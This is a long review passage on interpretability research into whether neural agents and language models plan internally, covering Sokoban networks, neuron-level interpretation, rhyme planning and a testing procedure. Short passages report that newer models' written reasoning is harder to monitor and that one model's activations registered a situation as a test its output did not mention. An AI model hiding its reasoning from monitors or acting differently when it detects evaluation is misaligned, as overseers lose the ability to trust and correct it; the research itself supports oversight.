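Interpretability tools developed for transformers work fairly well on recurrent language models. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tested several on models such as Mamba and RWKV, which compress the preceding text into a state of fixed size. Three methods largely worked: steering with differences in average activations, reading predictions from intermediate layers (a relative of the logit lens), and probing for answers that a model had learned to withhold. They improved some of the methods by also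 using the compressed state. But these models, like transformers, have many distinct layers that each process a token once. The results are therefore weaker evidence about networks like the DRC, which apply the same layers several times to one input.

In some agents, the memory has several parts. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a recurrent model of its environment and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. Its state consists of a vector $h_t$, which a recurrent network updates, and a random sample $z_t$, which depends on $h_t$ and the new observation. The policy receives both $h_t$ and $z_t$. Because $z_t$ depends on $h_t$, it can carry old information as well as information about the new observation. To trace a memory circuit, a researcher would need to patch the two parts separately and together, and keep the random draws the same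 in both runs.

A *decision transformer*, a design from 2021, does not use a compressed memory. It learns from recorded play to predict the next action, given a list of past observations, past actions and the total reward still to be achieved. Each item has its own position in the input, so a researcher can patch the observation from six moves ago directly, and the attention weights indicate which positions exchange information. In the toy memory with repeated input, the value 6.51 at step 10 includes 0.53 from the input at step 4, but a researcher can't identify that share from the total alone. A decision transformer still has the input from step 4 as a separate item.

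This makes questions about memory easier, although later positions may hold processed copies of information from earlier ones. The model immediately loses anything older than its context window. If it keeps playing after an edit, its actions still change what it sees next, so researchers must still choose between letting it play freely and feeding it recorded observations.

### Reading single neurons

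The Sokoban network's readable channels bear on a debate that began in October 2026. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons in image and language models often respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says this explanation is wrong for InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the original evidence. A famous neuron in that model responds to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both have, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). Cammarata also found that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from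 almost none to 99–100%.

Research on language models supports the same conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

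*Media Monitor* also reports objections from Chris Potts, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and from Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the CoinRun study and puts current understanding of the best models' inner workings at under 0.01%. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), by colleagues of Cammarata, describes neurons as sparse and predictable units and reports that one model could do without most of them on any given token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies that paper's criterion to 23 models and shows that size is a further difficulty. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

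The DRC partly supports the case for single units, since its channels worked better than autoencoder features for reading the next move and better than probes for steering. But about half of its channels combine several directions or have no label. Channel L2H27 would pass Shone and Dunlap's test because it never marks the agent's square and the next action at the same time, but pooling its activations from all ticks would make it appear to have two unrelated functions. In a recurrent network, unlike a feedforward one, a label may need to specify the tick as well as the channel.

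The DRC may also be unusually easy to interpret. Its gates act on each number separately, which favours storing information in individual channels, and it has many channels for a small board that is always visible. Training the same design with 8 or 16 channels per layer instead of 32 would show whether the channels stay interpretable when the network has less capacity.

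## Whether the findings extend to other agents and to language models

A DRC that plays Sokoban may be an unusually easy case. Its hidden state has the same layout as the board and the game's rules are local, so a small filter can extend a path and researchers know where to look for it. Bush and colleagues expect a similar spatial match in some other agents, such as convolutional networks that play Atari games. For Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, they suggest probing for the bricks the agent will remove over the next ten hits. They don't expect such a match in an agent that controls a simulated robot through fully connected layers. That agent's activations have no spatial layout, so a researcher would have to probe a whole layer at once and guess what a step of the plan looks like.

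### Sokoban without extra ticks or memory

Repeated ticks are not necessary for planning. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and runs them once per move, like an ordinary recurrent network. After 100 million training steps, it solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and five thinking steps let it solve another 5.3% of the medium levels. Probes detected its plan only in the later layers, with planned box pushes in layers 6 to 8 and the agent's own planned moves in layers 8 and 9. The plan took more moves to form than in the DRC(3,3). Steering the agent with the probes' vectors worked only after the researchers multiplied the vectors by four.

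Networks with a single layer give weaker results. A DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and gained only 0.8% on medium levels from thinking steps, although its plan was readable and steering the agent's route worked very well. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tested a DRC(1,1), which runs one layer once per move. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 72.3% (a figure caption gives 60%), and it was worse at predicting distant pushes than the probe on the DRC(3,3). Thinking steps helped this network too. For the DRC(3,3), the levels that needed more thinking steps had longer solutions, but this wasn't true for the DRC(1,1). The smaller network therefore probably can't use the time to plan further ahead.

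A ResNet has no memory between moves, so it has to rebuild any plan at each move. In the 24-block ResNet that Bush and colleagues trained, probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about layer 10, and probes for the agent's moves up to about layer 16. This suggests that the network computes where the boxes should go before it computes the agent's path. Steering was very successful at the first layer, although the probes were more accurate at later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that a plan is easiest to change when the network has only begun to form it. However, an edit this early might instead change the network's representation of the board, for example by representing the short route as blocked, and the other 23 blocks would then plan around the obstacle.

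The ResNet described earlier seems to spread its plan over several layers. The probe that read all of them together had an F1 score of 84.5%, while the best single-layer probe reached only 63.9%. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this plan as causal, but in the ResNet experiments they report, they only read activations and didn't edit them.

These networks show that planning in Sokoban doesn't depend on the DRC's recurrence. But they all still keep separate activations for each square, so the findings may still depend on having a board-shaped state like the DRC's.

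### A less predictable game

Like Sokoban, Mini PacMan is played on a grid, but its future is harder to predict. The agent eats food in a 13 by 13 maze while ghosts chase it, and a power pill lets it eat the ghosts for 20 turns. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on this game and looked for the agent's route over the rest of the episode, using the label that had worked in Sokoban, but found little sign of it. After some experimentation, they found that probes could predict the agent's movements over the next 16 steps.

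Probes on a single square could predict whether the agent would visit that square, but they needed the neighbouring squares to predict the direction well. The network may encode each direction across several positions. Alternatively, it may mark only the squares the agent will visit, and a probe that covers a line of marked squares can infer much of the direction from them.

The decoded paths often led to a pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of them changed during play. This would make sense for a planner, because the ghosts keep moving and a complete route would soon be out of date. But the researchers settled on the 16-step label after another label had failed, and they didn't test whether editing these paths changes the agent's moves. They call the results very preliminary.

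### Foraging without a board-shaped memory

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents whose memory has no spatial layout. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96 by 96 grid. Each agent sees only a window of 9 by 11 squares and has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The agent is a recurrent network with 512 hidden units, trained by PPO, with no built-in component for predicting the environment.

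The researchers analysed the agent with methods that neuroscientists use on animals. In a new arena, the agent first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where it had found food. A regression on these choices showed that it preferred patches it had visited recently, and patches where it had seen more cows, eaten less often and met fewer predators. A network without recurrence did much worse, so the behaviour depends on memory. It needn't involve planning, because an agent could score each remembered patch by such features and head for the best one without representing the steps on the way.

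Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked for a plan inside the network by training a linear decoder to predict, from the hidden state, how far and in which direction the agent's position would shift over a given number of steps. The decoder outperformed their baseline, the agent's average displacement, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. But this baseline is weak, because an agent at the eastern edge of the arena can't move further east, so even a decoder given only the present position could outperform it. A decoder given the agent's position and recent movement would be a better comparison.

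The more serious problem is that these agents didn't learn from reward alone. Training also required them to output their own position $p_t$, with the additional loss

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert^2\bigr],$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the network's estimate. When the researchers removed this loss, the decoder no longer did better than chance. The agents performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The decodable future positions are therefore not an example of a plan that emerged from reward, and without interventions we can't tell whether they affect the agent's route.

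### When part of the plan is written out

Developers now train many language models with reinforcement learning, often to solve problems or to act in an environment. Unlike the agents above, these models can write a plan down. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses a fixed number of layers to compute each token, then takes the text so far as input for the next token. The model can therefore hold a plan in its text, in its activations, or partly in each.

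A model's written plan can be read without a probe and is easy to test by editing the text. Suppose a model running errands writes "first the bank, then the chemist", and a researcher swaps the two places and lets it continue. If the model now goes to the chemist first, the text influences its actions. If it still goes to the bank first, it may be following a plan that it formed in its activations while reading the task, or it may have noticed that the bank closes at noon and corrected the edited plan, much as the Sokoban agent resisted edits that would have got a box stuck. To distinguish these two explanations, the researcher has to intervene on the activations as well as the text.

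Written reasoning can also leave out steps that the model has worked out internally. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, written reasoning will reveal less of what such models plan.

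### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence that a language model can plan without writing the plan down comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and another possible rhyme, "habit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

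They then edited these features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green", and the words before it changed to lead there. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the edit affected both a word several steps later and the choices in between, as look-ahead requires. The two active rhymes show that the model had alternatives, but not that it compared the lines they would lead to, so this isn't yet evidence of search.

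Later tests found that such planning is far from universal. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applied its causal criteria to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. On the same kind of poem, Gemma improvised, choosing the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. On short programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar tasks. Further training to follow instructions refined planning that the original model could already do.

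Hanna and Ameisen compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models were better at simple planning, such as writing "an" because "accountant" would follow. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom used it to shape the words well before it. So if a feature for the rhyme is active at the start of a line, that alone does not show that the model is planning the line. Since the ability grows with size, failures in small models are weak evidence about the largest ones.

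### Values that the model's choices ignore

An agent that plans also has to evaluate its options. Luo, Pan and colleagues' *Represented but Not Used* (2026) tested whether language-model agents represent how good an action is even when they choose a worse one. The study covered three models in two tasks. In Grid, the model moves through a 5 by 5 maze towards a goal. It is shown only the four adjacent squares at each step, but earlier observations stay in its prompt. In WebShop, it searches a simulated shop for a product that fits an instruction.

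The language models did poorly and often repeated themselves. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in 12.64% of 1,400 mazes, and in 81.2% it alternated between two actions at least once. The Sokoban agent's cycles usually gave it time to improve its plan, but these models kept repeating moves after events in the maze gave them reason to try others.

To label the actions in Grid, the researchers measured the shortest path to the goal after each possible move, assuming that squares the model hadn't seen were free. In WebShop, they let the model continue 40 times from each product it could click on and averaged the final rewards. They trained linear probes to rank the actions from the model's activations, then compared the probes' rankings with the model's choices. They also used the probes to steer the models, as explained below. The last two columns give the success rate in Grid and the average reward,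 out of 1, in WebShop.

| Task and model | Probe right, choice wrong | Choice right, probe wrong | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 14% | 30% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 58% | 64% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 59% | 68% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% | 0.417 | 0.458 |
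| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% | 0.358 | 0.452 |

Luo and colleagues call this gap *value-policy dissociation*. They emphasise that the probe is right and the choice wrong much more often than the reverse, but this asymmetry mostly reflects the probes' accuracy. In Grid, the probes ranked the best action first in about 98% of states or more, so the probe could be wrong and the choice right in at most about 2%.

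It is unclear whether the models compute these values or the probes do. The researchers trained the probes on correct values, and other probes could read the map of the maze from the activations almost perfectly, so a value probe might partly compute its ranking from that map. The value probe got the order right even in states where the agent had to take a detour. A rule based on straight-line directions fails there, so the probe must use information about obstacles. A probe on an untrained copy of the model, or on the map alone, would show how much of the ranking the model itself had computed.

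Steering along the probe's own direction had little effect on the models' choices. The researchers therefore tried the reverse approach. A probe predicts values from activations, whereas their method, *Natural Value Transport*, learns how activations change when values change. It takes pairs of situations or actions, records the difference in value $\Delta v$ and in activations $\Delta h$, and fits a matrix $B$ that minimises

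$$\sum_i w_i \lVert \Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2,$$

where $w_i$ weights each pair and $\lambda$ keeps $B$ small. To raise the value of an action by $\delta v$, the researchers add $B\,\delta v$ to the activations. In WebShop, where each pair has only one value difference, the solution is

$$B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \Delta v_i\, \Delta h_i}{\sum_i w_i\, \Delta v_i^2 + \lambda}.$$

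This is essentially a weighted average of the activation differences, so it resembles the difference between group means, which also steered tool use better than a probe did. In later layers, these edits shifted the models' preferences more consistently than edits along the probe's direction. Random edits of the same size didn't reproduce the pattern.

However, the edits may change more than the value. To fit $B$ in Grid, the researchers compared pairs of observations in which a square was either blocked or free. The edit could therefore make the model act as if there were a wall, which would change its move even if the model never used a value. The cheese maze raised the same problem. In WebShop, the difference between two products also includes whatever makes one a better match, such as its colour or size.

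For the steering results in the table, the probe chose which action to favour and Natural Value Transport supplied the edit. All six results improved, which shows that the activations contain information the models could have used better. Some gains are small. Each Grid result covers 100 mazes, so GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal in only six more with steering. The researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles with the highest-scoring valid move, which could explain part of the gain unless the unsteered agent had its moves corrected in the same way.

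The study makes it plausible that some failures of language-model agents come from not using information they have. It doesn't show that the models compute an evaluation and then override it. In the chess network, ablating the look-ahead lowered the probability of the correct move even when the network didn't play it, so the look-ahead information did affect the choice of move. A similar ablation in the language models would remove the value information and check whether they choose worse actions.

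### What to expect at this scale

The larger Qwen model has about 25,000 times as many parameters as the DRC(3,3), and even the DRC's mechanism is only partly understood. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey says the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes finding out why a model misbehaved and monitoring models' activations, which he considers more urgent as their written reasoning reveals less. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a forum post from December 2025, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, whose team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly.

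A newer method translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector $h$ in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Both copies are trained to make the rebuilt vector close to $h$. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method compresses activations into something a person can inspect, but uses sentences instead of a list of features. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test, though its output did not mention one.

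Such a tool could help find unwritten plans, because researchers don't have to decide in advance what a step of the plan looks like. But the training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so when one mentions a plan, researchers still have to test that hypothesis by changing the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their case studies with independent methods.

Cammarata is more optimistic about understanding the networks themselves. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, far more of a large model can be understood than most researchers assumed.

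Knowing what a network's parts represent is not enough to explain its algorithm. Researchers have labeled most of the DRC's channels but still can't explain how the network decides which box to move next. A language model has many more parts, and it may plan ahead in one sentence but not in the next. For now, researchers can more realistically expect to answer questions about particular cases, such as whether a model has selected an action before it writes anything about it, and whether changing the representation of that action changes what the model does.

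## How to test a new agent for planning, and which experiments remain

The experiments on Sokoban and chess networks suggest a procedure for testing new agents. Bush and colleagues probed for concepts that would be useful in planning, watched the plan form, and confirmed that the agent's behaviour depended on it. The procedure below adds steps to rule out heuristics, check whether the agent compares plans, trace the mechanism and predict new behaviour.

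One forum post, *searching for searching for search*, argues that looking for search inside networks is so conceptually difficult that it may not be worth pursuing. Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by starting with a set of rival algorithms, because they can test which one an agent resembles before they agree on which ones count as search.

### The procedure

| Step | Control against a false positive | What a negative result means |
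|---|---|---|
| 1. List rival algorithms and find states where they predict different actions | Write the predictions down before running the agent | If no state separates two rivals, behaviour can't decide between them, but the network's internals might |
| 2. Collect many states where heuristics fail, and run the agent on them | Make similar changes to the state that shouldn't alter the best action | An agent that fails may still plan, but over too short a distance, from a misread board, or with another component overruling the plan |
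| 3. Probe for later actions | Train the same probe on the raw observation and on an untrained copy of the network | The plan may have a different form or cover a different stretch of time |
| 4. Edit the plan, and record the present action and later ones | Make random edits of the same size, and check that the real edit hasn't changed how the network registers the board | The probe may have found a by-product of the plan, or the network may have undone the edit |
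| 5. Look for the predicted consequences of several plans, including those the agent rejects | Test on states where local cues give the wrong answer | The agent may look ahead along one line without comparing it with others |
| 6. Trace the mechanism | Swap activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right | If swapping them harms performance, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, but the evidence from steps 3 to 5 still stands |
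| 7. Predict behaviour in new environments, then check | Compare with predictions made without looking inside the network | The explanation leaves out something that affects behaviour |

### A worked example with keys and doors

The example here is a hypothetical small transformer trained only by reward on levels like those below. It receives the whole grid at every move, with one token per square, and keeps no memory between moves. A is the agent, G is the goal, and the red key r and blue key b open doors R and B, respectively. Stepping on a key picks it up and removes the other key.

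```
Original level             Wall behind the blue door

.  .  .  .  G  .  .        .  .  .  .  G  .  .
.  #  #  #  #  #  .        .  #  #  #  #  #  #
R  #  #  #  #  #  B        R  #  #  #  #  #  B
.  r  .  A  b  .  .        .  r  .  A  b  .  .
```

In the original level, the agent should go right because the blue route takes eight moves and the red route takes ten. In the altered level, only the red route is open, and one step right makes the level unsolvable. The table gives the first move that each of three rival algorithms predicts, and it also covers two other positions for the extra wall.

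| Algorithm | No extra wall | Wall just right of the goal | Wall behind the blue door | Wall behind the red door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the nearest key | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Take the blue key unless there is a wall just right of the goal | Right | Left | Right | Right |
| Trace both routes | Right | Left | Left | Right |

Only the wall behind the blue door distinguishes route tracing from both heuristics. The wall behind the red door is the control, since it changes the picture just as much but shouldn't change the first move. To find more such levels, researchers could train a one-layer network on the same task and keep the levels it fails, much as Jenner and colleagues selected chess puzzles.

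For the third step, a probe could predict the direction in which the agent will leave each square. The layout largely determines the route, however, so an accurate probe might be computing the route from the layout itself. Researchers could control for this by using levels with two equally long routes, where two agents trained from different random initial weights will sometimes choose differently. They could train one probe on each agent's activations to predict the first agent's route. If the probe on the first agent's activations does better, those activations contain information about its choice that isn't easily readable from the layout.

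To test for look-ahead, the researchers would then edit only the planned moves beyond the blue door and see whether the first move changes from right to left. Since the network has no memory, they would have to repeat the edit at every move to redirect the whole route. The agent would also turn left if the edit made the network represent a wall, so they should check that a separate probe for walls gives the same reading before and after the edit.

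The fifth step needs labels for plans that the agent doesn't choose. A path-finding program can supply them by checking whether the goal is still reachable after taking each key. If a probe can read the answer for both keys, even in long, winding passages, the network probably predicts the consequences of the rejected choice too. Researchers could test whether it compares the two by including gems of different values in the training levels. Raising the value of a gem on the red route doesn't change the moves that either route requires, but an agent that evaluates its plans should switch to the red route once the gem outweighs the two extra steps.

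Suppose the sixth step shows that attention heads mark the squares from which the goal is reachable, and that these marks spread by one square per layer. In a six-layer network, a mark could travel at most six squares, so the researchers should predict that the agent will start choosing the wrong key when the passages beyond the doors are much longer than six squares. If the agent still chooses correctly, they have missed part of the mechanism.

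Predicting an agent's actions from its internal plan should be compared with simpler methods, such as running a copy of the agent in a learned model of its environment. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) found that such simulations predicted the actions of two model-free agents very well, and more accurately than internal plans predicted the actions of two explicit planners. But when they made the learned model inaccurate, the predictions from simulations generally lost more accuracy than those from internal plans.

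### Calibrating the tests

A positive result is stronger evidence of planning if the same tests are rarely positive for agents that don't plan. Suppose the tests are positive for nine out of ten known planners and three out of ten known non-planners. If a new agent seems equally likely to be either before testing, a positive result raises the probability that it plans to $0.9/(0.9+0.3) = 75\%$. If only one in ten non-planners tested positive, that probability would be 90%.

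The main Sokoban and chess experiments compared their results with random vectors or untrained networks, which can't provide these rates. Chung and colleagues partly addressed this by applying one test to four Sokoban agents. Two were explicit planners, MuZero and Thinker (an agent that learns how to use a world model). The third was a DRC(3,3). The fourth, which they classed as non-planning, was IMPALA, an ordinary actor-critic agent with a convolutional network and no memory. A separate network predicted each agent's next five actions from the current state and action, with or without information from inside the agent. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

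For MuZero, the predictor's accuracy rose from 40% to 87% when it also received the line of play that the search had visited most. Access to the activations improved accuracy moderately for both the DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues note that the activations might contain a plan, or might be easier to learn from than the raw board. This test therefore doesn't, on its own, distinguish the DRC from IMPALA, the supposed non-planner.

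It also falls short as a calibration. The predictor received MuZero's plan as an explicit list of moves and states, so the result doesn't show whether a probe would find a plan in a known planner's activations. And IMPALA may not be a non-planner, since the ResNets described earlier showed signs of planning even though they also lack memory.

Versions of MuZero could provide better-controlled test cases. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes variants that use search only for learning, only for acting, or for both, and varies the search depth. If a variant searches only three moves ahead, a good test should recover that limit. But a variant with search switched off may still plan, as may MuZero's raw policy.

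A planner's predictions needn't be very accurate. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that MuZero's learned model becomes less accurate over longer simulations, but that planning corrects for the errors. A test that requires accurate predictions of distant states could therefore miss a planner.

### A transformer that finds paths in trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a network whose algorithm is unusually well understood. The network takes a shuffled list of the connections in a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root, and outputs the path from the root to the goal. It has 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

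Suppose the connections include 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5 and 5→8, the path starts at 1, and the goal is 8. The next node could be 2 or 3, and looking at those two nodes alone doesn't settle which. The network works backwards from the goal, from 8 to 5 to 2 to 1, so it outputs 2.

The first layer copies the start of each connection to the position of its end, so that the token for "→5" also contains "2". It also copies the goal to the position where the network will produce its next output. In each later layer, an attention head looks up the current node and fetches its parent, which moves the search one level up the tree. The network has six layers, so it can climb at most five levels this way.

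To test this explanation, Brinkmann and colleagues used *causal scrubbing*, which replaces activations with those from another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. They took pairs of trees with the same node $\ell-1$ levels above the goal and swapped the output of the head in layer $\ell$. The share of performance that survives is

$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}},$$

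where $L$ is the average prediction error of the network after swapping, of random guessing, and of the original network. With invented errors of 0.2, 2.8 and 0.1, the share is $2.6/2.7$, or 96%. In the real network, it was close to 100% for paths of up to five steps.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at token positions it no longer uses for anything else, then joins them. Replacing the activations at these positions had no effect on paths of up to four steps and hardly any at five, but a large effect on longer paths. The network also has a fallback that favours children of the current node that aren't dead ends. Brinkmann and colleagues call this "one-step lookahead", but by the definitions used for chess and Sokoban it is a heuristic, because it doesn't represent a route.

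This makes the network useful for calibrating tests of planning. On short paths, the tests should detect look-ahead but no comparison of plans, because a tree has only one path to the goal. On long paths, they should detect a mixture of look-ahead and heuristics. However, the network learned from correct answers rather than reward. Using it to check probes and patching is also somewhat circular, because Brinkmann and colleagues identified its algorithm with those same tools.

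Building the algorithm into a network avoids this circularity. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that compiles a readable program into transformer weights. But *InterpBench* (2024) points out that most weights and activations in these compiled networks are zero, which makes them a poor substitute for trained ones. It instead offers transformers trained to implement a known circuit, with weights more like those of ordinary networks. In the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso recalls that it was very easy to find how toy models planned, but he came to think they were also unrealistic.

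To calibrate the procedure properly, one group could train several pairs of networks. One network in each pair would work backwards from the goal, while the other would use a heuristic that gives the same answer on most trees. A second group would run the whole procedure without knowing which was which. The test could also include a model that writes out its steps, so that its plan is visible. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies such models on the same kind of task, where they first write the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it.

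### What remains of Nanda's list

Nanda's 2023 list of open problems gives a rough measure of progress. The online table for tracking them, *RL interpretability*, records only one attempt, from April 2023, so some problems that look open may have been answered in less visible work.

| Problem | Status | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Find evidence for or against planning in the agents of Guez and colleagues | Largely answered | How the agent decides which box to move |
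| Interpret an agent that pursues the wrong goal | Partly answered | Whether the known edits change its goal or its perception |
| Predict from a CoinRun network's internals what it will do when the coin moves | Open | A prediction made in advance |
| Interpret networks like AlphaZero | Partly answered for chess | How the weights produce look-ahead, and more work on Go and very small games |
| Interpret a small transformer that finds shortest paths | Partly answered | The same analysis for one trained by reward |
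| Interpret a transformer that learns new tasks from examples in its input | Partly answered | Whether its strategy carries over to very different tasks |
| Find long-term planning in a language model trained on human feedback | Partly answered | What the feedback contributes, and how reward models work |
| Interpret small agents in grid worlds, control tasks and Atari games | Partly answered for grid worlds | Control tasks and Atari |
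| Do the same for agents that learn action values (Q-learning) | Open | Nearly everything |
| Clone an agent into a cleaner network | Partly answered | Whether the original has the same circuits |
| Follow circuits through training | Partly answered | The order in which the parts of a mechanism form |

*From Memories to Maps* (2025) studies how a transformer learns from examples in its input. The paper trains the transformer on navigation tasks inspired by rodent behaviour, gives it records of exploration in a new environment, and investigates what strategy it uses to reach the goal.

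Nanda suggested training a clone, a network that learns only to copy the finished agent's outputs. Reinforcement learning may leave behind circuits that helped early in training but no longer do anything, and a clone might lack them and be easier to understand. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* describes a three-layer decision transformer that imitates an agent trained by reward. The agent sees an object and then has to go to the matching object, which is in one of two places. This covers the first half of the problem. The second half is to look for the clone's circuits in the original agent.

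Researchers could train a smaller DRC to match the Sokoban network's action probabilities, then check whether the path channels reappear and the unlabelled ones disappear. The smaller network may produce the same moves with a different algorithm, so any mechanism found in it is only a hypothesis about the original until someone tests it by ablating the corresponding part of the original.

Studies of how circuits develop during training have so far tracked probe accuracy, the benefit of thinking steps, and the signs of the weights that make directions compete. A next step would be to ablate path extension, competition and backtracking separately at each checkpoint. If the network learns to extend paths before it learns to choose between them, it should go through a period when it marks two routes for the same box and often switches back and forth between them. Nanda was also interested in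 how the policy and the critic influence each other during training, which these measurements don't address.

### AI agents repeat the Sokoban study

AI agents may soon do some of this work. In the October 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, Du and Chung asked agents whether a trained Sokoban network forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. The agents worked in Station, an environment where they choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for each other. Each run had six agents (three using Gemini 3.1 Pro, two using Claude Opus 4.8 and one using GPT-5.5) with no internet access. It lasted 300 rounds, after which another agent wrote up the findings.

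Du and Chung had divided Bush and colleagues' paper into 11 findings beforehand. Over three runs, Station recovered 75.8% of them on average, while the other systems recovered between 6% and 19%:

| System | Probing (4 findings) | How plans form (4) | Interventions (3) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 99.1% | 63.9% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Claude | 52.8% | 0% | 0% | 19.2% |
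| AI Scientist-v2 with Gemini | 41.7% | 8.3% | 0% | 18.2% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with GPT | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 6.1% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 6.1% |

Station missed one of the four findings about how plans form, namely that they grow from both the boxes and the targets. It therefore recovered about 85% of the other three. An AI grader did the scoring, and one of the paper's authors, who didn't know which system had written what, agreed with the grader on 64 of 66 judgements.

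Persistence seems to matter. Station has a supervising agent that holds the others to their chosen direction for at least 60 rounds, and it regularly makes them review their work as an outside expert would. Without these two features, the score fell to 57.9% and interventions dropped markedly. Running longer helped much less, since Station had already reached 72.4% after 100 rounds.

The results suggest that AI agents can already do much of the probing, and some of the causal testing if something keeps them on track. They are worse at judging what is worth investigating. The same author rated 24 of their proposals for research beyond the paper and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 date from April 2026, so newer models may do better.

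However, the score measures agreement with one paper, and some of the credit depends on using the same methods, such as steering with a probe's own vectors. None of the 11 findings concerns the weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about automating the sixth step. The models may also have seen the paper in training, because it appeared in April 2025 and some of their knowledge extends to January 2026. Du and Chung think prior exposure to the paper can't explain the result, since the other systems and direct questioning failed to recover most of the findings.

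More importantly, the agents received a network that does plan, and the question they had to answer suggested that it did. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often they would report planning in a network that doesn't plan. Giving Station a mixture of networks that plan and networks built to follow heuristics would measure this error rate and help calibrate the tests the agents choose.
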